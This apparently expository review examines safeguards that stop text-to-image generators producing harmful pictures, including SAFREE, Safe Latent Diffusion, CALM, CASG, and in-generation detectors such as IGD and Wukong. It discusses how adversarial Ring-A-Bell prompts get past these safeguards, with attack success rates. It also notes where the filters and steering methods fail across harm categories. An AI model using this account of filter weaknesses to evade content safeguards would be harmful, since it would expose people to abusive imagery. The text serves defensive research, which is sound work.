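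EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules more than enforcement of its existing ones. The European Commission's investigation had still not produced a decision when the new ban began. The next day, NewsIreland.EU reported in *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites, which undress people in photographs, were still accessible in the EU.

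The reply is also more convincing for filters than for evaluations. When a classifier is used as a filter, another part of the system can check consent. But researchers use the same scores to calculate a "safe rate", the share of a generator's images that are not harmful, and readers may take it as a measure of the whole product's safety. If a generator made 1,000 swimwear pictures and a classifier flagged none, its safe rate would be 100 percent. If 300 of them were edits of real people made without their consent, a rate that took consent into account would be 70 percent.

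Other safeguards protect least against stereotyping across a set of images. A woman who finds a sexualised picture of herself can complain, and a platform can remove it, but someone who asks for one surgeon and gets a man has nothing to report. Only the company running the generator routinely has enough of its output to see the pattern, and it has to count the images to find it.

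## Does the text encoder keep the policy categories apart?

Some safeguards work by editing the embeddings a generator's text encoder makes from the prompt. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known example. The user lists phrases for unwanted content, and the method treats the subspace containing those phrases' embeddings as toxic. It then leaves out each token of the prompt in turn. If the rest of the prompt is more than 1 percent further from the toxic subspace than is usual for that prompt, the missing token was bringing the prompt closer to it. SAFREE then removes the part of that token's embedding that lies in the subspace.

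A user can give SAFREE a list that covers only one kind of harm. SAFREE can cover a whole policy this way only if the categories are close enough together for one fairly small subspace to contain them. Yoon and colleagues found that prompts designed to produce nude images were closer to the nudity subspace than ordinary captions were. Their results for other harms were uneven. On the video generator CogVideoX, SAFREE cut the share of unsafe videos from 76 to 30 percent for sexual prompts, but only from 73 to 64 percent for racist ones. The second drop is consistent with a change from 33 to 29 unsafe videos out of 45.

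### Comparing the categories

Park and colleagues tested whether the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a single harmful region. For each of the seven I2P categories, they had ChatGPT write 30 harmful words or short phrases and 30 harmless counterparts, such as "cord" for "noose" and "redness" for "bleeding". They used the unrelated harmless topics and dog-breed groups from the first section as comparisons.

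For each list, they found the few directions along which its terms vary most, and then measured the principal angles between the resulting subspaces. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the angles are

$$\theta_i = \arccos \sigma_i(U^{\top} V)$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the product, which run from 1 for a shared direction to 0 for one with no counterpart. The floor and a wall of a room are both planes and share the line where they meet. Their principal angles are therefore 0 and 90 degrees, with an average of 45. The study also reports overlap, the average of the squared σᵢ, which is 0.5 for the floor and the wall.

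| Subspaces compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Random subspaces of the same sizes (expected) | about 0.01 |
| Unrelated harmless topics | 0.021 |
| Harm categories | 0.028 |
| Dog-breed groups | 0.076 |

The harm categories overlap slightly more than the unrelated topics do, by about an eighth of the gap between the unrelated topics and the dog breeds. Dog breeds are a demanding comparison because every term names a dog, while the harm lists mix nouns, adjectives and phrases. The harm figure is also an average over 21 pairs of categories, so it could hide a close pair such as violence and shocking content. Still, it agrees with plots by Xiang and colleagues, in which SAFREE-style directions for different categories diverged in the text encoder as well as during denoising.

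The subspaces also depend heavily on which terms they are fitted to. When Park and colleagues fitted two subspaces to different samples of five terms from the same harm category, the average overlap was 0.34. With samples of 20 it was 0.65, but a list of 30 is too short for two separate samples of 20, so these must have shared some terms or come from a longer list. Harmless topics gave similar results (0.37 and 0.73), which suggests that the instability comes from short lists and has little to do with harm.

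### Covering a category nobody listed

Coverage is the share of an embedding's squared length that lies in a subspace, averaged over a list of terms. In the first section's example, a plane accounted for 56 percent of the bleeding forearm and 20 percent of the first-aid lesson, so its coverage of the two together is 38 percent. Park and colleagues fitted a subspace to six harm categories and compared its coverage of the seventh with its coverage of the six:

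$$\text{held-out transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{coverage of the seventh category}}{\text{coverage of the other six}}$$

If the subspace covered 60 percent of the six and 24 percent of self-harm, the ratio would be 0.4. A ratio near 1 would mean the subspace had captured something common to all harm. The actual ratios were far below 1 and varied between categories, and adding more directions to the subspace didn't bring them up to 1.

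Some of this gap would appear with any subject. A subspace fits the terms used to build it better than it fits new ones, so even 30 new terms for violence would probably score below 1 on a subspace fitted partly to violence. A fairer test would compare the seventh category with new terms from the other six.

Effective rank estimates how many directions a list of terms really uses. If pⱼ is the share of the variation that lies along direction j, then

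$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big)$$

The effective rank is 4 when four directions each have a quarter of the variation, but about 1.2 when one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each. Park and colleagues report an effective rank of around 22 for individual harm categories and 187.47 for all seven together. They conclude that a safeguard that deletes a single subspace would have to delete a great many directions to cover every harm.

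The length of the lists limits both numbers. Thirty terms can vary in at most 29 directions around their average, and the pooled 210 terms in at most 209, so longer lists could give higher values. The study reports no effective rank for harmless lists, and a list of 30 kinds of food might also score about 22.

The pooled figure, 187.47, is also too high to be consistent with the others. Under the study's formula, the effective rank of seven pooled lists can be at most the sum of their separate effective ranks, plus 6 for the differences between their averages. Seven lists at 22 each give a maximum of about 160. The researchers may have calculated one of the figures differently. A corrected value would probably still be large, because the categories share so few directions, but the reported one is not a reliable count of the directions harm takes up in the encoder.

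### How one boundary can still work

Park and colleagues' linear classifier caught 94.5 percent of new harmful terms with one flat boundary. This may seem to contradict the finding that the categories share few directions.

The two results are compatible because the angles don't depend on where each category is located. Before measuring them, Park and colleagues subtracted each category's average embedding, so the angles compare only how the terms vary around that average. Suppose every embedding has three numbers. The first is 1 for all harmful terms and 0 for all harmless ones. Sexual terms differ from each other only in the second number, and violent terms only in the third. The angle between the two categories is then 90 degrees, but a boundary at 0.5 on the first number separates both from all harmless terms.

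For the same reason, a large angle doesn't show that the encoder keeps two categories apart, just as two streets that cross at right angles still share a junction. Researchers would have to train a classifier to tell self-harm from violence to find out whether the encoder distinguishes them. The classifier in this study learned only to tell harmful terms from harmless ones.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 classifiers on the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, each for a narrow kind of harm such as employment scams. In all but one of the model's layers, a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the combined squared length of the 55 classifiers' vectors. All 55 classifiers compared their harm with the same safe prompts, so they could all learn whatever distinguishes harmful requests in general. Subtracting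 the averages removes that kind of difference, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of the finding for image generators. Part of the common direction may also reflect peculiarities of the safe prompts, because there were only ten of them and average accuracy fell from 90 percent on similar prompts to 65 percent on other datasets.

A direction that detects harm may also be useless for removing it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) removed a learned "unsafe" direction from the output of a generator's text encoder, and the share of unsafe images did not fall (15.6 percent before, 16.8 percent after). Changing the whole encoder had more effect. Generators trained on the same filtered images produced 14.7 percent unsafe images with CLIP as the encoder and 9.6 percent with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained for safety.

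Parts of the encoder respond differently to different harms. In *AEIOU*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined CLIP's attention heads, the small units that work in parallel within each layer. One head separated violent and hateful prompts from harmless ones, but not sexual prompts. Another separated sexual and hateful prompts, but violent ones overlapped with the harmless prompts. The researchers then built two detectors that combined all the heads. One used a general harmful direction in each head, and the other used a separate direction for each of seven categories. The general detector caught 97.6 percent of self-harm prompts and 98.6 percent of hateful ones, while the category-based detector caught 99.5 and 98.0 percent. A general boundary can therefore work almost as well as seven separate ones, even though individual heads respond to different harms.

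Those detection rates may overstate how well the detectors recognize harmful prompts. The harmless prompts were captions of ordinary photographs, and Wang, Chen and colleagues had removed any that contained sensitive words. The prompts for the seven categories were image-generator prompts from I2P, which can look entirely innocent. The general detector still flagged more than 96 percent of the milder I2P prompts, so it may partly have learned to tell image-generator prompts from photo captions.

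### First aid on the harmful side

Park and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged 27.0 percent of safety-adjacent terms, or about 40 of 150, compared with 3.4 percent of general harmless terms. The safety-adjacent terms came from five permitted subjects: combat sports, historical conflict, action entertainment, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery.

The word lists explain some of these mistakes. "Bleeding" is in both the self-harm and medical lists, and "skinning" is in both the shocking and butchery lists, so the classifier can't get either term right in both places. These two terms account for little more than one percentage point of the 27. A bigger problem is that many "harmful" terms name subjects that policies usually allow. The self-harm list includes "depression" and "cry for help", and the violence list includes "warfare". A classifier that learns to treat "warfare" as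 harmful will probably flag "military history" too. But "doctor", "nurse" and "athlete" appear in both the general harmless lists and the safety-adjacent ones, which makes the safety-adjacent set easier than it should be.

Deleting a pooled harmful subspace also damaged safety-adjacent terms more than general harmless ones. Park and colleagues looked up each term's ten nearest neighbours in the encoder's vocabulary before and after the deletion. Harmful terms lost the most neighbours, as intended, followed by safety-adjacent terms and then general harmless terms. Deleting a larger subspace increased the losses for both harmless groups. If "bandage" no longer has medical words as its neighbours, a request for a first-aid poster may produce something else.

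The researchers repeated their tests on two other text encoders, T5 and the larger OpenCLIP encoder used in the image generator SDXL. They found the same overall pattern in both, although terms kept less of their original meaning in T5.

### Correcting only the categories a prompt evokes

The remedy that Park and colleagues propose, CALM, moves a prompt towards harmless counterparts instead of deleting a subspace. It starts by comparing the prompt with each of the 210 pairs:

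$$\text{margin} = \cos(\text{prompt}, \text{harmful term}) - \cos(\text{prompt}, \text{harmless term})$$

A prompt with a similarity of 0.30 to "noose" and 0.24 to "cord" has a margin of 0.06 for that pair. CALM combines the margins in each category into a score weighted toward the largest. It then selects up to three categories with scores above zero and leaves the prompt unchanged if there are none.

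The scoring leans towards intervening. If a category had only two pairs, with margins of 0.1 and −0.1, the prompt would be no closer to the harmful side on average, but its score would be 0.043 and CALM would select the category.

For each selected category, CALM averages the differences between harmful and harmless terms to get one direction, then moves the prompt's tokens along it towards the harmless side. Suppose a token's embedding has a length of 10 and lies 2 units towards the harmful side of the self-harm direction. CALM requires every token to be on the harmless side by at least 5 percent of its length, which is 0.5 units here, so it moves this token by 2.5 units. It would move a token of the same length with no component along that direction by 0.5 units. CALM also steers the picture away from the selected categories during the first 30 percent of the denoising steps.

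The main results come from Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, as scored by NudeNet.

| Generator | No safeguard | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7 | 27.8 | 7.6 |
| SDXL | 69.6 | 30.4 | 24.1 |
| SANA 1.5 | 39.2 | 27.8 | 16.5 |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0 | 32.9 | 19.0 |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 43.0 |

CALM outperformed the other methods on every generator, but it was much less effective on the newer ones, especially FLUX.1. The figures cover only nudity, so they are limited evidence for a method meant to handle several kinds of harm.

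For the other categories, Park and colleagues used a judge model on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On 379 I2P prompts, CALM reduced the average rate across the seven categories from 37.8 to 15.9 percent. With a second judge, CALM was only about level with the best competing safeguard. In another test with 20 harm categories, the rate fell from 32.0 to 11.5 percent with CALM and to 20.5 percent with SAFREE. SafeCLIP reached 9.0 percent, but its developers had trained it on data from the same collection. This test had only ten images per category for each method.

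It is less clear that CALM works because it selects categories. In a test on 30 adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 45.6 percent of the time after one pooled subspace was deleted, compared with 6.7 percent with CALM. The rate was also 6.7 percent when CALM could use all seven categories instead of at most three, though the pictures matched the prompts slightly less well. Most of the improvement in safety therefore seems to come from the matched pairs and the extra steering during denoising. CALM also uses only one direction within each category, although the study found that each category varies along about 22. Its success with one direction suggests that the general difference between harmful and harmless terms, which the angles leave out, is useful in practice.

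The evidence that CALM spares harmless pictures is weaker. On ordinary captions, CALM hardly changed FID, which compares the overall look of generated and real pictures, or CLIPScore, which rates how well a picture fits its prompt. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show that both of these standard measures can miss real damage. They found that DES, a safeguard that retrains the text encoder, improved FID and lowered CLIPScore only from 26.5 to 25.5. But on TIFA, a test that asks detailed questions about each picture, such as how many objects it shows and what colours they are, performance fell by 6.2 percent overall and by 13.0 percent for food.

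CALM may do less damage than DES because it leaves the encoder unchanged. SAFREE also leaves it unchanged, and in Yoon and colleagues' tests it lowered the TIFA score only from 0.803 to 0.790, but those tests used ordinary captions rather than safety-adjacent prompts. For safety-adjacent prompts, Park and colleagues show sample pictures but don't count how often CALM spoils one. Benchmarks of excessive caution don't necessarily measure this either. *OVERT* (2025), for example, counts a refusal only when a generator returns no image or a fully masked one, so it would not count a first-aid picture with the wound missing.

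### Words and ready-made categories

The study's geometric results all come from single words and short phrases. "Cutting" is in the self-harm list, but a real prompt might contain "cutting bread" or "cutting hair". The study also summarises each term in one embedding, whereas the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 receives a separate embedding for every token, so two prompts with similar summaries could still lead to different pictures. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the text encoder, and suggest extending the analysis to the denoising network.

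The choice of categories limits the findings too. ChatGPT wrote terms to fit seven headings taken from I2P, and nobody edited the lists by hand. "Kidnapping" is under both illegal activity and violence, and blood appears under three headings, as "bleeding", "bloodshed" and "bloodbath". CALM still worked well when the researchers had two other language models write new lists, which shows that the safeguard doesn't depend on particular words. But the new lists used the same seven headings. If the encoder groups harmful terms in some other way, for instance by whether they involve an injured body, these tests would not reveal it. Researchers could look for such groups by clustering the embeddings without labels and checking whether self-harm, violence and shocking content form three clusters or one.

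## Does steering away from one category steer away from the others?

The text encoder runs before the first denoising step. Safety guidance acts later, on the denoising network's predictions, and harms that seem unrelated when described in words could still overlap in those predictions. If they do, a safeguard aimed at one policy category should give some protection against the others.

### Subtracting a list of keywords

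Safety guidance began with Safe Latent Diffusion. Schramowski and colleagues join their 20 harmful keywords into a single text and feed it to the text encoder like a prompt. At each denoising step, the network makes one prediction without any text, one with the user's prompt and one with the keywords. The keyword prediction minus the no-text prediction is the harmful direction at that step, and the method subtracts it from the prompt's direction:

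$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \lambda\,\big[(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}) - \mu\,(\epsilon_{\text{harm}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})\big]$$

As before, λ is the guidance scale. The factor μ has its own value for every number in the grid:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min\big(1,\; s\,|\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{harm}}|\big) & \text{if } \epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{harm}} < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

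Here s sets the strength of the correction and τ is a threshold. (The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but it also describes clipping the factor to avoid faults in the image, which only "min" would do.)

In the first section's example, the prediction for one number was 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it, and a guidance scale of 7.5 gave 0.40. Suppose the prediction with the keywords is 0.15. At the medium setting, where s is 1,000 and τ is 0.01, μ is 1 and the result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.04 − 0.05) = 0.025. If the prediction with the keywords is 0.11 instead, the prediction with the prompt is higher by 0.03, which is more than τ, so the result stays at 0.40.

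The three weaker settings make no corrections for the first 7 to 15 steps, so that the composition can form. The maximum setting corrects from the first step, and its threshold is so high that μ is 1 almost everywhere. The no-text prediction then cancels inside the bracket, which leaves λ(ε_cond − ε_harm). The method also adds a running average of earlier corrections, but otherwise the picture moves in the direction of the difference between the prediction for the prompt and the prediction for the keywords.

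At this setting, the share of I2P images that the classifiers flagged fell from 39 to 9 percent. The same 20 keywords reduced it by at least two-thirds in each of the seven categories. Schramowski and colleagues think most of the images still flagged are false alarms, since Q16 wrongly flags about 9 percent of harmless images. Based on these figures, using one list for every harm looks like a good idea.

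### When the category doesn't match

Xiang and colleagues tested that idea by steering Stable Diffusion 1.5 away from one category at a time. They used Safe Latent Diffusion with its default keywords on 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark for video generators. The table shows the percentage of images that a classifier flagged as harmful, and the change in percentage points, recalculated from those rates.

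| Steered away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts | Change (sexual) | Change (violent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 52.8 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 | −64.0 | −26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 | −7.8 | −46.6 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 | +5.2 | −18.2 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 | −2.6 | −34.2 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 | −61.4 | −32.4 |
| All categories | 48.8 | 13.6 | −18.4 | −39.2 |

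The paper reports a fall of 64.1 points for hate and sexual content together, but 67.2 minus 5.8 is 61.4. It also calls the 64.6 percent rate for illegal activity an increase, although the rate without steering was higher.

Steering away from the matching category worked best for both sets of prompts, but steering away from other categories reduced violence much more than sexual content. On violent prompts, the sexual-content direction achieved 57 percent of the drop that the violence direction did, and the illegal-activity direction achieved 73 percent. On sexual prompts, the violence direction achieved only 12 percent of the drop that the sexual-content direction did, and the illegal-activity direction had almost no effect.

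Nudity rose only under the hate direction, by 5.2 points, or 26 images at one image per prompt. If the two sets of images were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. So the table is strong evidence that steering away from hate doesn't reduce nudity, and weak evidence that it increases nudity.

### Two sets of prompts, two classifiers

Xiang and colleagues also scored the images from the two sets of prompts differently. For sexual prompts, they used NudeNet's detector and counted an image as harmful if any exposed body part scored above 0.5. For violent prompts, they used Q16, which has no separate category for violence.

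This could produce some of the asymmetry by itself. Q16 may stop classifying a violent picture as "negative" because it has lost its nudity, its blood or just its gloomy atmosphere, so many different directions could lower the score. NudeNet responds only to bare skin, so it would pass a sexual picture that steering had turned into a bloody one. The researchers argue that reducing one harm can amplify another, but to show this they would need to run both classifiers on both sets of images.

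The choice of keywords also affects the result. In the default list, "weapons" appears alongside drug use, theft and vandalism, and it probably belongs to the illegal-activity category. When Xiang and colleagues used only the phrase "illegal activity", the violent rate was 34.6 percent, compared with 18.6 percent with the default keywords. Much of the apparent transfer from crime to violence may therefore have come from a few violent keywords in the illegal-activity category.

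### Other keywords and models

Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and the results above come from one keyword list. In their appendix, Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with only the seven category names and with 42 more specific keywords. They also tried SAFREE, which edits the prompt's embeddings, and Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 model that uses a transformer as its denoising network. These are the rates for sexual prompts:

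| Setting | No steering | Sexual | Violence | Hate | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 20 keywords | 67.2 | 3.2 | 59.4 | 72.4 | 48.8 |
| Category names only | 67.2 | 12.2 | 32.9 | 72.7 | 42.9 |
| 42 keywords | 67.2 | 2.8 | 58.2 | 67.4 | 25.8 |
| SAFREE | 67.2 | 32.6 | 68.8 | 72.6 | 63.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0 | 7.8 | 40.4 | 50.2 | 18.2 |

The matching direction won in every setting, and combining all the categories always cost some protection against sexual content. The size of the loss varied a great deal, from 45.6 points with the default keywords to 10.4 on Stable Diffusion 3. (The last row's fall from 51.0 to 18.2 is 32.8 points, which the paper prints as 31.8.)

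The asymmetry between sex and violence is less stable. With category names only, the word "violence" roughly halved the sexual rate, a drop of 34.3 points, while the sexual direction lowered the violent rate by only 18.0 points. This is the reverse of the main result, which used the same model and prompts. The effect of steering away from violence on sexual content seems to depend on which words are used to represent violence.

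The rise under the hate direction is no more robust. The rate rose by 0.2 points with the 42 keywords, and it fell slightly on Stable Diffusion 3.

For violent prompts, every direction lowered the rate in all five settings. The violence direction always lowered it most, and the combined list came second. The gap between those two was at most 7.8 points, and it was 1.2 points on Stable Diffusion 3. A user worried about violence would therefore lose little by using the combined list, whereas one worried about nudity could lose most of the protection. The appendix reports identical combined results for violent prompts with the 20-keyword and 42-keyword lists, which may be a copying error.

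Safety guidance may barely work on newer generators. Park and colleagues applied Safe Latent Diffusion to four of them, using the Ring-A-Bell prompts, which are meant to produce nudity. The attack success rate fell from 73.4 to 64.6 percent on FLUX.1 and from 39.2 to 38.0 percent on SANA 1.5, but rose from 69.6 to 70.9 percent on SDXL.

### Do the directions disagree, or does the list dilute them?

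Xiang and colleagues propose two causes: the directions conflict, and combining them weakens each one. Because of the conflict, steering away from hate can change a sexual picture in irrelevant ways or even increase the nudity. The weakening comes from averaging. If seven directions of equal length were all at right angles, their average would contain only a seventh of each. Directions that pointed in opposite ways would cancel.

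To show how the categories' directions differ, the researchers plotted each one as an arrow at several denoising steps. Some arrows nearly overlap and others point in opposite ways. The arrangement changes between steps, so two categories with similar directions early on may have different ones later. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to three by principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average first. That subtraction can make directions with a large shared part look opposed, so the plots are better evidence that the relations between directions change than that the directions oppose each other.

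For the weakening, they calculated a "retention ratio" for each category k at each step. Their definition simplifies to the cosine similarity between the combined direction and the category's own:

$$\text{retention}_k = \frac{g_{\text{all}} \cdot g_k}{\lVert g_{\text{all}} \rVert\, \lVert g_k \rVert}$$

On sexual prompts, the ratio for the sexual direction was notably low, so the combined direction pointed mostly elsewhere, as the explanation predicts.

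Safe Latent Diffusion gives the network all the keywords in one text and gets one prediction from it, rather than averaging seven directions. About half of the 20 default words concern injury, cruelty or weapons, while only "sexual", "nudity" and perhaps "obscene gestures" concern sex. The direction from that text could therefore lean towards violence, with no separate directions to cancel each other. This would also explain why the combined list did so well on violent prompts.

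Dilution alone doesn't explain the 42-keyword results either. Adding the hate keywords to the sexual ones raised the sexual rate from 2.8 to 28.2 percent, but adding all the remaining categories lowered it to 25.8 percent. With the default keywords, adding hate had raised the rate by only 2.6 points.

### Following one category at a time

Xiang and colleagues propose a remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), that chooses a single category at each denoising step. It computes a direction for every category, measures the cosine similarity of each with the prompt's direction, and applies Safe Latent Diffusion using only the closest category. If the similarity is 0.42 for sexual content and 0.31 for violence, CASG subtracts only the sexual direction at that step. It can switch to violence at a later step if that becomes the closest category.

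CASG also works with SAFREE, where it picks the category whose subspace contains most of the prompt's embedding. The embedding is fixed before denoising, so this version can't switch categories partway through.

The table gives the percentage of images that count as harmful for four sets of prompts. An image counts as harmful if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. Language models wrote the prompts in CoProv2.

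| Prompts | No safeguard | Safe Latent Diffusion | With CASG | SAFREE | With CASG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 42.2 | 12.7 | 10.2 | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| T2VSafetyBench | 58.3 | 25.2 | 9.8 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52.3 | 15.7 | 9.8 | 24.2 | 17.5 |
| CoProv2 | 28.2 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 11.8 |

CASG helped in every comparison and hardly changed the standard quality measures on ordinary captions. On I2P, its relative improvement over Safe Latent Diffusion was largest for sexual content, at 61.2 percent, compared with 19.0 percent for self-harm and a low of 1.0 percent for harassment. One would expect the large gain for sexual content if it had been given too little weight in the combined list.

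Much of the largest improvement, 15.4 points on T2VSafetyBench, depended on the default keywords. When Xiang and colleagues replaced them with synonyms, Safe Latent Diffusion alone reached 14.8 percent, and CASG lowered that to 10.6. Rewording the list achieved about two-thirds of the improvement without selecting a category.

It is also unclear how much the switching contributes. The researchers had GPT-4o choose one category from the prompt and keep it throughout. This gave 12.3 percent on T2VSafetyBench, close to CASG's 9.8, but 20.1 on the Unsafe Diffusion prompts, worse than the combined list. They blame both misread prompts and the fixed choice, but the comparison can't separate the two. Testing a version of CASG that kept its own first choice would better isolate the effect of switching.

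With seven categories, adding CASG to Safe Latent Diffusion raised the time per image from 4 seconds to about 10 because of the extra predictions, but CASG added almost no time to SAFREE.

Park and colleagues tested CASG on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the Ring-A-Bell prompts. It lowered the attack success rate against Safe Latent Diffusion from 64.6 to 48.1 percent, but raised the rate against SAFREE from 27.8 to 72.2 percent, not far below the 79.7 percent for a generator without any safeguard. These prompts are adversarial, so their embeddings may lie closest to the wrong category, and a safeguard that corrects only one category then leaves the harmful one uncorrected. Park and colleagues were comparing CASG with their own method, CALM, which can correct several categories at once and had an attack success rate of 7.6 percent. In their earlier test, CALM blocked attacks just as well when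 it could use all seven categories. It gives each category its own correction instead of merging the keywords, so using many categories need not weaken a safeguard.

### A shared direction from matched pairs

A single direction can cover several harms if researchers build it from examples of each. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 pairs of prompts from six safety categories. Each pair describes the same scene with and without one harmful detail, such as a bloodied corpse lying on a pavement and a man lying still there. They averaged the differences between the paired prompts into one direction and added it to the text encoder's output, so this method, like SAFREE, acts before denoising.

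They tested it on newer generators with the full I2P set, again counting an image if Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. They also tried a random direction and one made from the names of the six categories, similar to the keyword text in Safe Latent Diffusion. The rates are in percent.

| Direction | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 28.6 | 38.4 | 30.4 |
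| Average of matched pairs | 8.5 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| Category names | 14.9 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 28.3 |
| Random | 28.1 | 29.9 | 22.2 | 17.1 |

The averaged direction cut the overall rate by more than half on every generator. Category names worked moderately well on the two Flux models but did little or nothing on the other two. This suggests that some of the trouble Xiang and colleagues found comes from representing harms with lists of words. However, the pairs covered six categories, so the result doesn't show that a direction for one harm protects against a harm the pairs left out.

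On Qwen-Image, steering along the random direction lowered the harmful rate by 42 percent, more than the category names did, while the match between pictures and ordinary captions fell from 0.332 to 0.279. Disrupting a generator enough can make its pictures look safer to these classifiers, whatever the direction means. Xiang and colleagues' table has no random or harmless direction for comparison, so some of the drop in violence under the sexual and hate directions could come from this kind of disruption. Disruption can't explain all the results, because the hate direction left nudity as common as before.

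*DiSCO* also reports broad protection from one shared intervention, which optimises the prompt using the same human-labelled references for every category. The researchers added it to four existing safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With every safeguard, the share of images that Q16 flagged fell in all seven I2P categories, and the average across categories fell by 48 to 69 percent. Q16 labels images "negative" without distinguishing kinds of harm, so the drop for self-harm prompts, for example, doesn't necessarily mean that fewer images depicted self-harm.

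Knowing a prompt's category still helped when the directions came from matched pairs. Poppi and colleagues built a separate direction for each category and tested them on Flux1-Schnell. Choosing directions by each prompt's I2P label produced harmful images less often than using the single shared direction, and the images matched their prompts about as well. An equal mixture of all the category directions gave a harmful rate between the two. A safeguard in a real product would have to guess the labels, which the benchmark supplied in this test.

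## Where and when inside the generator do kinds of harm take shape?

Safety guidance changes the denoising network's predictions while a picture is forming. Other researchers leave those predictions unchanged and train a small classifier that uses them to predict whether the finished picture will be harmful. A company could use such a classifier to stop generating a harmful picture early. These classifiers also help show where and when harm appears inside a generator, because each one reads a known signal at a known step.

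*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced IGD (in-generation detection), which reads the predicted noise. The detector in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) reads signals from further inside the network. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) turns the half-finished grid into a rough picture and classifies that. The accuracies in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the three methods.

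| Detector | Signal | Step | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | Predicted noise | 5 of 50 | Harmful or harmless | 89–96%, depending on the category |
| Wukong | Features inside the denoising network | 10, usually of 50 | A probability for each of seven categories | 86–95% for harmful or harmless |
| FlowGuard | A rough decoded picture | 20 of 50 | Harmful or harmless | 86–91% on generators used in training, 74–89% on others |

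### Predicted noise at step 5

Yang and colleagues trained IGD on predictions from Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 200 I2P prompts from each category and an equal number of captions from ordinary photographs. They tested it on 100 new prompts per category, again matched with captions. Accuracy was 89.0 percent for violence and illegal activity, 89.5 for sexual content and self-harm, 90.0 for shocking content and 90.5 for harassment. Hate reached 95.7 percent, but only 47 hate prompts remained for the test. Accuracy on hate fell to 87.2 percent on Stable Diffusion 2.1. When they set the threshold to catch 95 percent of self-harm prompts, IGD also flagged 29 percent of the harmless captions.

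IGD's labels come from the prompts, so every I2P prompt counts as harmful whatever picture it produces. When Liu and colleagues used SDXL, a different generator, to make ten pictures from each I2P prompt, only 32 percent were unsafe. If the share were similar here, a detector that flagged 90 of 100 I2P prompts would stop at least 58 harmless pictures. Like the AEIOU detectors, IGD may therefore have partly learned the style of prompts people write for image generators.

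Style can't be the whole explanation, because IGD was also 89.7 percent accurate on prompts from the web forum 4chan that earlier researchers had chosen because their sentences resembled photo captions. Those prompts were openly toxic, however, and Detoxify, a text-only classifier, was 99.7 percent accurate on them. The test therefore shows that abusive wording can be detected in the predicted noise, but not that a harmful picture can.

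The evidence for separate categories is weaker. In another test, the researchers trained a classifier to choose between eight labels, the seven I2P categories and "clean". It recognised 94 percent of the clean prompts but only 67 percent of those for shocking content, its best result for a harm category. Random guessing would score 12.5 percent, so the predicted noise carries some information about the kind of harm. Faulty labels may account for some of the errors, since I2P's categories come from keyword searches.

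Narrower subjects seemed easier to separate. The researchers plotted the predicted noise for 50 prompts on each of three subjects, blood, nudity and shooting, and the three groups formed distinct clusters, as did bicycles, boats and trains. The plots are only suggestive because they used t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two and can exaggerate gaps. But they fit the idea that the network separates things that can be drawn, such as blood, more cleanly than it separates broad categories such as "harassment".

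One result locates a change between the text encoder and the denoising network. Sexual prompts and their adversarial versions formed separate groups in the text encoder's output, but their predicted noise largely overlapped. IGD was about 94 percent accurate on adversarial prompts even though it was trained without them. Evidently, prompts that differ as text can lead the network towards the same kind of picture.

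Accuracy was 91.0 percent at step 5, fell to 80.8 percent at step 15 and rose again to 90.3 percent at step 50. It should not have dipped if harm simply took shape bit by bit. Perhaps the early predictions mostly reflect the prompt and the late ones the picture, with neither very clear in between, but the study did not test this.

### Seven categories at step 10

Wukong uses a signal closer to the policy categories. Denoising networks of the older type have cross-attention layers, which compare each patch of the half-finished picture with each token of the prompt to determine which tokens should influence that patch. Liu and colleagues reused the last of these layers but replaced the prompt with seven category words, and trained further layers to turn the matches into seven probabilities. They wanted one word per category, so "self-harm" became "wound". A first-aid slide would presumably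 match that word well too, so the trained layers have to learn from examples how to distinguish it from self-harm.

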